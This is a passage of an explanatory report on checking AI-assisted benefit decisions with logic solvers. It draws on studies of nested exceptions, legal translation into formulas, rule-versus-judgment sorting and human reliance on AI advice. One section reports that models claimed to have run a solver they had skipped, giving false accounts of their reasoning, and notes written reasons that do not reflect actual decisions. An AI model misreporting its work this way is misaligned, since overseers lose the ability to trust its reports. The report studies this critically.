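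The solver can also return a small set of statements that cannot all be true together, known as an unsatisfiable core. Here the core would contain § 2(2), the formula that counts travel money, and the two amounts. From a refusal letter based on this core, Ana would learn that the dispute is about €90 and which clause to argue over.

The model's references to the source text need a separate check. In the system Simpson and colleagues describe, every passage of the source text has a label, the model must cite a label for each rule, and a program checks whether that label exists. If it doesn't, the program looks for similar text and may attach the rule to a neighbouring clause.

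Even a genuine citation can mislead. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* points out that amending laws usually state only the new wording, so a system has to reconstruct which version applied on a given date. If the city had raised its limit to €1,500 on 1 May, a formula with the new figure would cite the right section but be wrong for a flood in April. A provision may also make no sense without the words that introduce it. One item in Brazil's constitution names religious bodies and temples, but only the surrounding text shows that it limits what public authorities may do to them.

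### What a solver can check about "good cause"

In the formulas, "good cause" is a condition that is either true or false, and neither the statute nor the dates determine which. If the statute counts only wages as income, the solver finds no contradiction whether it assumes that Ana is eligible or that she is not. This is the right result, because the law and the recorded facts leave the matter open. An authority should then refer the question to whoever may judge it, instead of refusing the claim because eligibility is unproven.

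The solver can still show that good cause is the only question left to decide. It can also compare an agent's finding with the file, and would catch a draft that wrongly put the father's death after the deadline. If the city has issued guidance, for instance that a parent's death in the last ten days of the filing period excuses a short delay, the solver can check whether the dates fit. It can search for pairs of files with identical recorded findings but opposite results, although it cannot determine which result is wrong.

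The danger is that an agent fills the gap with a premise of its own. If it adds, for example, that any death within ten days of the deadline is good cause, the solver will apply that premise exactly as it applies the statute. A sensible design would therefore mark every premise that has no source in legislation or published guidance and send it to a reviewer.

Unstated premises are common even in ordinary legal text. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements by strict logic. In 71 of them, a statement originally labelled as implied by the contract did not strictly follow from it. One contract covered information "regardless of the way or form" of disclosure. To conclude that it covers spoken information, a reader must add the premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Almost any reader would do this without noticing, but two trained annotators agreed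 on only 81% of labels, so people also differ about which assumptions a text permits.

### Models that lose track of exceptions

Simpson and colleagues tested whether models can apply rules whose exceptions have exceptions. All three researchers work for Aethis, which builds the solver-based tool in the comparison. They wrote 225 cases under two British citizenship requirements, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. Each model received the full rules and a list of facts. They tested eight models, but did not test every model on every set of cases.

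Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In logical form, an applicant passes if

(hours ≥ 500 AND licence) OR (age ≥ 60 AND NOT orbital) OR hours ≥ 1,000.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the last condition, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in every run. Most of the models seemed to treat the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

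| Wrong answers | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | Not retested | 2 of 58 (3%) | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 0 of 68 | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10%) | 1 of 68 (1%) | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (9%) | 8 of 68 (12%) | Not tested | 2 of 74 (3%) |
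| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25%) | Not retested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 12 of 58 (21%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| Solver | 0 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 74 |

The strongest models made no mistakes on the two citizenship requirements, which have alternative routes but no nested exceptions. Every error in the March tests went against the applicant. Opus 4.6 got seven cases wrong, and when each was run ten times, it failed all 70 attempts. Prompting it to consider every exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

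The solver's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because every system was scored against hand-written formulas and the solver ran those same formulas. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. In this test, a model first extracted the facts, and the solver then applied rules that the company's software had drafted from the task descriptions. This combination got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 working alone.

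GPT-5.4 alone scored only 63%, mostly because of the prompt's format. On one task, its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% when the worked examples were left out. On the six randomly chosen tasks, the solver's advantage over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. The advantage was clearer on hearsay, a rule of evidence with several conditions, where the combination of model and solver scored 96% and the models alone scored 74% to 85%. However, the researchers had seen the hearsay cases while developing the rules.

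By April the best models had nearly caught up with the solver on nested exceptions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since. The better argument for a solver is now stability, because a compiled formula, including any errors in it, stays the same until somebody edits it. Opus 4.6 improved and Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse within weeks, with no announcement or change of name. An authority that approved a model on its March results would have been using a different version in April. Caputo's trigger for material model changes addresses this problem.

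### Three failures that remain

A solver prevents mistakes in combining conditions, but not a wrong translation of the law, wrong facts, or reasons that do not reflect the decision. These failures need different checks, as variations on Ana's file show.

| Failure | Invented example | Check that can catch it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The formula counts travel money, which the statute excludes | Test cases that lawyers have solved independently | Running the solver again |
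| Wrong facts | The agent reads her registration date as 1 November | Comparing each entry with its source document, or asking Ana | Test cases for the formulas |
| Reasons that do not reflect the decision | The letter blames a missing death certificate, but the agent also refuses her when the certificate is there | Changing the stated ground in a copy of the file and deciding it again | Reading the letter to see whether it sounds right |

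### Testing the translation

Early attempts to have models translate legal rules into formal logic often reduced accuracy. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked seven models whether a simplified hospital insurance policy covered nine claims. The models first answered directly and then translated the policy and the claims into Prolog, a programming language for logic. Accuracy was lower with Prolog for six of the seven models, falling from 78% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 78% to 41% for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" where the policy meant "or", so its version would exclude an injured firefighter only if he was also at least 80.

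Wang and colleagues' more recent results are not much better. They asked five models whether a contract implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 63% of the time when it answered directly and 75% when a solver ran its formulas. The other four models did worse with the solver, and two of them fell below 48%, the score for always choosing the most common answer.

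The solver did shift the errors from false claims towards missed implications. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed an implication that was not there in 12% of all cases when it answered directly and in 1% with the solver, but the share of cases in which it missed a real implication rose from 10% to 22%. In a benefits office, missed implications hurt applicants if staff treat a missing proof of eligibility as a reason to refuse.

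Leaving a case unresolved to avoid an error is useful if the case then goes to a person. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-5 calculated the tax owed in short invented cases. When it answered directly, it was right in 76% of cases and wrong in 24%. When it translated the facts into Prolog and a solver applied rules written by people, it was right in 50%, wrong in 2% and gave no answer in 48%. At these rates, direct answers on 10,000 similar files would produce 2,400 errors, while the solver would produce 200 and leave 4,800 files for officials. The better choice therefore depends on how accurately and cheaply officials decide those files.

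Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the figures in the tax rules and the cases, because models may have memorised published test questions. They found that memorisation had inflated the models' scores and that models combined with a solver handled new figures better. Benefit limits often change every year, so an authority needs a system that applies the current amount rather than one from its training data.

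The most encouraging result comes from *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, October 2026), which had models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model alone reached 66% accuracy. The full system compared each cell of a form with human-written returns from OpenTaxSolver, a tax program, and repaired the code that caused any difference. It then got every cell right on 51 returns not used in the repairs.

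This is good evidence that testing can find and remove translation errors, at least where the law is mostly arithmetic and trusted answers already exist. For a new benefit, someone has to work out the answers by hand. The tests will also miss any situation their writers forgot to include. Robodebt's averaging formula would have passed a test suite in which everyone earned the same amount each fortnight, and a suite without travel allowances would not reveal the dispute over Ana's income.

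### Checking a food-benefit letter against the rules

A solver can also check a decision someone else has made. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a tool that checks whether the stated explanation for a food-benefit decision agrees with the rules of CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's manual into formulas, each with its section number. The researchers then reconstructed the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts from 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status.

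Each case had a faulty copy, with the outcome reversed but the explanation unchanged. The solver should accept the original and reject the copy. It did so without error in four of the categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was much less precise in identifying which provision the faulty copy violated. On a measure that reaches 1 only if the solver identifies every relevant provision and no others, it scored 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income.

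The test used letters with obvious faults, such as one that says someone's income is too high and then grants the benefit. It did not include subtler defects, such as an outdated limit or a second ground that the letter left out. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formulas cannot fully capture open standards and discretion.

The worked example also shows that a factual entry can depend on a legal question, in this case whether unemployment benefit counts as income. A man in San Diego earned $728.11 a month in a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit the tool applied, so it accepted the county's explanation for ending his food benefit. At the hearing, he said that someone had told him the unemployment benefit would not count. Without it, his income would have been far below the limit.

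Another provision counts unemployment benefit, so the county was right. But the tool had received the total as a fact and only compared it with the limit. It would also have accepted the letter if the county had included money the law excludes. The hearing exposed the issue because the man could say what he thought was wrong with the total. A check against his payslips would have confirmed the amounts but not shown whether they belonged in the total.

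Most tests of rule application do not test whether a model can extract the facts from a case file. The 225 cases used by Simpson and colleagues listed the facts in separate fields, such as age and flight hours, so the models had no documents to misread or pages to overlook. High scores on such cases do not show how often an agent would enter wrong facts from a real file.

### True reasons and useless advice

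A model may also claim to have run a check that it skipped. Wang and colleagues gave models logical formulas and told them to reach an answer by running the solver. All five models skipped the formal reasoning and reported results that conflicted with the solver's actual output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83% of the time this way, more often than when the real solver ran its formulas, but its account of how it had reached its answers was false. An authority that wants proof of a formal check should therefore store the solver's own output rather than the agent's report of it.

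*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* found that accurate reasons can still be useless to an applicant. In one of its invented cases, a model's explanation cited a family's high assets as a bar to public housing but left out that owning a suitable home also barred admission under the federal rules.

The study tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program calculated every independent reason for each refusal. When several reasons apply, an explanation that gives only one true reason is rarely enough, because changing the facts it cites can reverse the decision only if the explanation covers all of the reasons.

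Three models then judged the explanations. They rated 84% to 89% of them at 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings barely separated explanations with valid advice from those without it. Given one of each, a judge would favour the valid one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the judges instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved raised this figure to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. A second model can therefore be a useful reviewer if the authority asks it whether the request would be approved and has tested that it can answer that question.

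The study tested some of the newest models in this research, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave valid advice in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier average dropped to 84%, so about one explanation in six would not have helped. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on these hard cases from 76% to 93% but barely helped the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

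These figures are generous, because the study counts advice as valid if *some* change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't specify which. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases. Eleven of the 13 were small models, so the range probably understates how well a frontier model would do.

Prompts that asked for every applicable rule helped the weaker models a great deal and the frontier models by at most five percentage points. Three small models did best, averaging 95%, when the researchers supplied the complete list of reasons. For conditions that code can decide, this suggests having the program compute every ground for refusal and using the model only to put those grounds into readable language.

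### Law and sympathy in one appeal

Changing a file and having an agent decide it again can also show how the agent exercises judgment when no program can compute the right answer. *Judge AI* did this with a war crimes appeal that 31 judges had decided in the earlier experiment, and that 91 law students had also decided. The defendant was either a remorseful officer who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. An earlier decision supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

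Like the students, GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and showed no measurable response to sympathy. The judges responded to sympathy and did not follow the earlier decision. When the earlier decision supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it in about 40% of cases.

The researchers repeated the test 14 times with different settings and newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro. Twelve of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy affected Llama 4 Scout's decisions but not Gemini 3 Pro's. *Judge AI* suggests that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. This seems doubtful, because the details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

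A model's written reasons may not show what determined its decision. In one variation, the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account. Its decisions then no longer varied with the earlier ruling, but 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. The researchers could detect this mismatch only by comparing decisions on files that were identical except for the precedent. A single explanation would not have revealed it, and a solver would have found no error in the logic.

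A single case cannot show that models are more faithful to the law than judges. The earlier decision was persuasive but not binding, so a judge who departed from it broke no rule, and one could argue that remorse is relevant to the defendant's intent. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each version. Repeated runs of one model measure how stable that model is, not how a range of decision-makers would behave. *Judge AI* treats GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a sign that it was the worse judge, but the experiment has no correct answer to test this against.

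The result is also hard to apply to benefits, because a good-cause clause makes some sympathetic facts legally relevant. An agent that ignored the death of Ana's father would misapply the law, and so would one that excused her because her letter was more moving than another applicant's. A city could test for both errors by altering copies of her file. Her case should be weaker if the death is moved from 2 May to the previous year, but rewriting her letter in plainer words should not affect the decision.

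## Tests of whether models can tell a fixed rule from a judgment

A logic solver can handle "good cause" safely only if somebody has first marked it as a term that needs judgment. Lawyers could do this sorting, but an authority with thousands of provisions may well ask a language model to do it, or let an AI agent sort conditions as it works through a case. A sorting mistake is hard to repair later, because the sorting determines whether anyone considers how the term applies to the case.

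The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Rhodes illustrates them with the firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. If a model sends "material" to code, the program clears every disclosure that mentions a conflict, although nobody has assessed whether the conflict was material. The result looks the same as one from a proper check, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years. If the model instead sends the three-day limit to a reviewer, the reviewer wastes time comparing two dates, but the answer will probably be right and a manager can see the wasted time.

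Authorities often plan to handle unreliable models by referring difficult cases to a person. This does not help when a model mistakes a judgment for a fixed rule, because nothing marks the case as difficult. If a city's model turned "good cause" into a closed list of accepted reasons, an applicant with an unlisted reason would be refused within seconds, without any official reading her letter.

### Four models and 832 conditions

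Rhodes gave four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) one condition at a time to label as a fixed rule or a judgment, with no option to express doubt. The test used 832 conditions from six collections, and repeated runs with different instructions and wordings produced about 22,000 labels.

Two collections had obvious answers. One consisted of instructions that a program can check, and the other of open-ended tasks where somebody has to judge the response. Three collections came from real rules: the EU's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which regulates American brokerage firms), and the operating rules of an AI agent that handles credit. Rhodes also included invented conditions with known labels.

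The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If they agree on a share *p* of the items and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

For example, GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA as fixed rules, and Llama labelled 145, with 39 in common. Both models labelled another 84 as needing judgment, so they agreed on 123 of the 231, or 53.2%. Random labelling in the same proportions would give 41.8% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

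This was the lowest value for any pair of models on the regulatory text, where kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.50. On the two collections with obvious answers, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. The models could evidently tell a rule from a judgment in clear cases, but many legal conditions are not clearly one or the other. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA conditions.

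Kappa can make disagreement look worse than it is. Two coders who screened incidents for *The Law of Stop* (2026) agreed on 91% of them, but kappa was only 0.47 because most incidents belonged to a single category. For GPT-4o and Llama, kappa is low mostly because GPT-4o found 41 fixed rules and Llama found 145. Even if Llama's had included all of GPT-4o's, kappa would have been only 0.23. The two models largely agreed on which conditions were the safest to code.

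An authority could allow for this if each model were always equally cautious. The table shows that they were not.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgments mistaken for rules | Regulatory text: rules mistaken for judgments | Credit agent: judgments mistaken for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

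GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules misled all four models because the rules read like database entries. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can easily read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the program would only confirm the agent's own claim. A benefits office has the same problem if its case software includes a box marked "good cause: yes/no".

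### Unclear law or unreliable models

One objection is that the conditions are ambiguous and that sensible people would disagree about them too. Rhodes replies that real ambiguity would make all the models uncertain, whereas they gave confident and opposite answers. This reply is weak because the test did not let the models express uncertainty.

The effect of rewording is better evidence of unreliability. When Rhodes put neutral wording around a condition without changing its meaning, Opus changed its label for 33% of the disputed conditions but only 5% of the undisputed ones. The figures for GPT-4o were 44% and 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed no clear difference in this test, so not every model has this fault.

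When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples to the instructions, the share of disputed conditions in the AI Act fell from 65% to 34%. But the models were right on only 58% of the 71 regulatory conditions on which they newly agreed. Calling all 71 fixed rules would have been right 75% of the time. In nearly all the errors, the models sent a fixed rule to a reviewer, so the instructions had mostly made them more cautious. With eight different but equally correct examples, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 76%. On the credit agent's rules, the longer instructions did not reduce disagreement.

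An authority therefore cannot judge its sorting guidelines by how much agreement they produce. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) gives the same warning about three models that agreed with a kappa of 0.858 when classifying passages of privacy policies. The models probably learned from much of the same data, so they may make the same mistakes.

The greatest weakness of Rhodes's study is that a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so some of the "mistakes" in the table may only be disagreements with that model. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, and GPT-4o was again the most cautious. This time, however, all four models erred mainly towards caution, mistaking 3% to 18% of the judgments for fixed rules but 45% to 85% of the fixed rules for judgments.

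Rhodes attributes the change to the larger units, since a whole rule usually contains at least one condition that needs judgment. That is plausible, but the finding that models err in opposite directions on regulations still depends on labels assigned by a model. The figures for the credit agent are also imprecise because they are based on 24 judgments from a single system. Rhodes works for Confidential Core AI, a company in the field.

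The four models are also well behind those available in late 2026. Rhodes later added a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It mistook 41% of the judgments in the regulatory text for rules, and 92% of those in the credit agent's rules, more than any of the original four. Longer reasoning evidently does not solve the problem by itself, but results from a model this small are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The older models already differed widely, with Sonnet sorting about 85% of the regulatory conditions correctly by the reference labels and GPT-4o only about 51%.

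### How sorting mistakes add up

A provision is safe to automate only if every condition in it has been sorted correctly. If a provision has eight conditions and a model sorts each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it sorts all eight correctly is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At Sonnet's 85%, the probability falls to about 27%. To get all eight right 95% of the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.4% on each condition.

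These figures overstate the danger. Mistakes probably cluster in badly drafted provisions, so more of the other provisions will be entirely correct than the calculation implies. Many mistakes also only waste a reviewer's time. If one mistake in five treats a judgment as a fixed rule, a model with 95% accuracy avoids that error on all eight conditions about 92% of the time (0.99⁸).

Rhodes assumes that an agent must sort conditions again for every action, which is too often for a person to check. A public authority has an easier task. The conditions for emergency support are the same for Ana as for every other applicant, so the city can sort them once and have its lawyers review the list. A national government would still find models useful for sorting conditions, since US federal regulations contain more than a million binding restrictions, according to a count Rhodes cites.

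### Testing the program as well as the label

Rhodes proposes a remedy in two stages. In the first, several models sort each condition independently, and a condition passes if all of them call it a fixed rule. On the regulatory text, 33 conditions passed and 32 of them were fixed rules, a precision of 97%. But the text contained 153 fixed rules by the reference labels, so this stage found only 21% of them and would have left the other 121 to reviewers. This stage did less well on the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistakes and seven of the 41 conditions that passed needed judgment.

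In the second stage, a model writes a short program for the condition and the system tests how it behaves. The program fails if it only requests the final answer under another name, or if it relies on data that the agent can write. Its result must change when the tester changes a relevant fact, and stay the same when the tester only rewords the record. For example, a program that compares Ana's registration date with the date of the flood could pass, but one that reads a "good cause" box filled in by the agent would fail.

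Rhodes tried the second stage on the credit agent's 73 rules, using 36 invented records. The stage passed 20 conditions, three of which needed judgment. Precision rose only from 83% to 85%, while the number of fixed rules the system could automate fell from 34 to 17. Rhodes acknowledges that this result missed the study's target. A program can also pass when it covers only part of a condition. For example, one of the credit agent's rules contained three duties, but its program checked only one.

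Two tests that required less work failed to distinguish fixed rules from judgments. Rhodes first compared each program's results with another model's verdicts, and accepted the program if they always matched. Among conditions where those verdicts varied from case to case, 67% of those with accepted programs were fixed rules, hardly more than the 62% among all such conditions. Rhodes also had a model extract the facts from the same records five times, expecting less stable answers where a condition needed judgment. On the 20 conditions tested, stability distinguished rules from judgments no better than chance. An agent that gives the same answer on every run about whether Ana had good cause may be making the same judgment each time.

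### How far people agree

These results count against using models only if people sort conditions much better. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) provide the closest human comparison in *The challenge of open-texture in law*. They divided 20 law students into pairs and asked them to mark the open-textured words in parts of four European legal texts, including the GDPR. Kappa within the pairs averaged 0.24 when the students worked alone, and 0.70 after each student had reviewed the words that only their partner had marked. The higher figure is not evidence of independent agreement, because accepting a partner's suggestion is easier than disputing it.

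The students' 0.24 is near the bottom of the models' range on regulatory text. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the students picked words out of running text while the models labelled conditions that someone had already separated. Still, the result gives little reason to trust one lawyer's sorting much more than one model's.

Guitton and colleagues found open texture in 48% of the GDPR's clauses when they counted only the words that both students in a pair had marked independently, and in 75% when they counted every word that any student had marked. An authority that keeps a clause out of code whenever one reviewer finds open texture in it will automate fewer judgments by mistake, but its officials will have far more clauses to handle.

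People differ even more when they write the code. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode sections of Australia's Copyright Act separately. On average, each pair shared 4% of their terms and none of their rules. The assistants then spent two hours agreeing on key terms before encoding other sections, and the overlap rose to 58% of terms and 1% of rules. After the researchers tidied up names and formatting, the overlap in rules was 17% for the first round and 39% for the second.

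These percentages compare the text of the code, not its results, so they exaggerate legal disagreement. For example, one participant treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into eight. But some differences did concern the law. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use of a work is fair. Two participants encoded this as a duty to consider those matters, and the third did not.

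Programmers have to make choices even when they automate a speed limit. In an experiment described by Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, 52 programmers separately wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that this simple rule took unexpected thought. A programmer must decide, for example, whether a car that stays above the limit for ten minutes has committed one violation or several hundred.

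Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, recommend that teams use a shared glossary and written guidelines, and keep testing their code on scenarios until the number of errors is acceptable. This should make the code more uniform, but it cannot establish the correct reading of every provision. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that only courts can settle what a provision means, and that they do so only when somebody disputes it.

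Models may be more useful for flagging terms that might require judgment than for deciding whether they do. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models on the GDPR. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.84 and Llama 2 scored 0.67 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a model flags every open-textured term and nothing else. Twelve people assessed the models' output, and the study again found low agreement between human annotators.

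Some of this success may come from recognising familiar phrases. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) compared a language model with a simple search for phrases such as "reasonable period" in 20 Greek laws, and their results overlapped by more than 70% on vague terms. A phrase search would find "good cause" in the rules on emergency support but miss "lived" and "income", ordinary words that also need interpreting in Ana's claim.

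A condition can also start to need judgment after lawyers have sorted it correctly. Guitton and colleagues describe a pregnant driver in Texas who received a ticket for using a lane reserved for cars carrying at least two people. She argued that her unborn child counted, because the US Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion. Counting the people in a car had looked like a fixed rule until she contested the ticket. An authority should therefore review a condition's label whenever somebody raises a plausible reading that the code does not allow.

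## Studies of officials deciding alone and reviewing machine output

How consistently an AI agent needs to judge good cause depends partly on how consistently officials judge it. Approval rates alone don't show this, because an official who refuses 70% of claims may be strict or may receive weaker claims than her colleagues. Random assignment rules out differences in the claims. When a computer hands out files in the order they arrive, every official gets roughly the same mix over a few hundred files, so large differences in approval rates must come from the officials. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes American immigration court data, compares this to a drug trial with judges in place of the drugs.

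### How much the result depends on who decides

Asylum cases show the widest differences. In San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers about six years of decisions. In New York City, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. TRAC publishes rates only for judges with at least 100 decisions, so chance explains little of this. If 50 judges each decided 100 cases and all had a true grant rate of 50%, their recorded rates would typically range from about 39% to 61% by chance.

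However, these ranges compare the two most extreme judges in a court, and a court with 50 judges is more likely to have an extreme one than a court with five. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) adds that some judges work on specialised dockets, so they do not receive a random mix of cases. Court size does not fully explain the ranges, since El Paso and Tucson each had five judges, but denial rates ran from 14.7% to 81.0% in El Paso and only from 55.6% to 71.7% in Tucson. Nationality does not explain the gaps either. In the early 2000s, a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

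Disability appeals allow a more careful comparison. *Social Security Disability* (Government Accountability Office, 2017) analysed 3.3 million decisions by administrative law judges from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. It compared judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles of leniency, so that a few outliers could not produce the result. After adjusting for the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and other factors, it estimated that a typical claim would succeed 42% of the time before the stricter judge and 88% before the more lenient one. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the gap was 20 percentage points. The data did not measure the severity of impairments, but random assignment of cases to judges makes it unlikely that severity accounts for much of the gap.

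Appeals do not always even out such differences between examiners. In most state offices, software assigns each new disability claim to the next available examiner. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2012) studied these initial decisions and tracked who received benefits up to six years later, after any appeals. For an estimated 23% of applicants, the final result depended on which examiner first handled the claim. Younger people, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented in this group.

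Approval rates can also hide inconsistency. Suppose one official approves 60 of 100 files and a colleague would approve 40 of the same 100. They disagree on at least 20 files, and on all 100 if the colleague would approve exactly the 40 that the first official refused. To compare officials fairly with an agent, an authority should therefore give copies of the same files to several officials and to several runs of the agent.

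Agreement between officials does not show that they are right, as recent asylum figures illustrate. Judges denied 94% of cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Trump administration had fired many judges and hired others, but denials also rose among judges who stayed. Of 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by 33 percentage points on average. When judges deny nearly every case, their denial rates cannot differ much, so the court may well look more consistent than it did. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases probably explain part of the rise. Even so, an agent tuned to match the decisions of 2021 would apply a very different standard from one tuned to those of 2026.

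### Officials who receive a machine's advice

Advice from an agent could narrow these gaps, but only if officials follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common experimental design in which a person answers a question, sees the machine's advice and may then change the answer. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting good advice. If an official agrees with an agent on every file, only files with known errors can show whether the official is relying on it the right amount or far too much.

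In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts. Automation bias would have led people to follow the algorithm more often than the experts. The researchers found no such effect in the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, or in the later two, with 904 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants.

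The later experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or from experts made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but could not be tested in the experiment.

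The finding on automation bias does not rule out overreliance, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. Participants also judged a hypothetical teacher, and an official who signs drafts all week may behave differently. *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow's interview study of frontline officials who used algorithmic tools at work, reached a similar conclusion. Most officials combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence of this, however, because people may not notice when they defer.

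Trials with real decisions are rarer. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the assessment did not make the decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites this trial and addresses how to design experiments for people who use a tool repeatedly. A single session cannot reveal users' habits, which matter a great deal in a benefits office.

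Language models can also generate arguments for their recommendations, but evidence that this helps is mixed. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted reoffending and income with the help of an AI system, and a language model analysed the details of each case. Showing people an analysis of every detail did not significantly improve their decisions. When an algorithm chose which analyses to show according to their likely effect on the reader, people decided more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately. This result is encouraging, but a system that can influence reviewers in this way could presumably also steer them towards wrong answers.

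*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a task closer to legal review. Participants checked an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. One group also received an AI-written list of questions to research. The list did not improve results overall. After searching online, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

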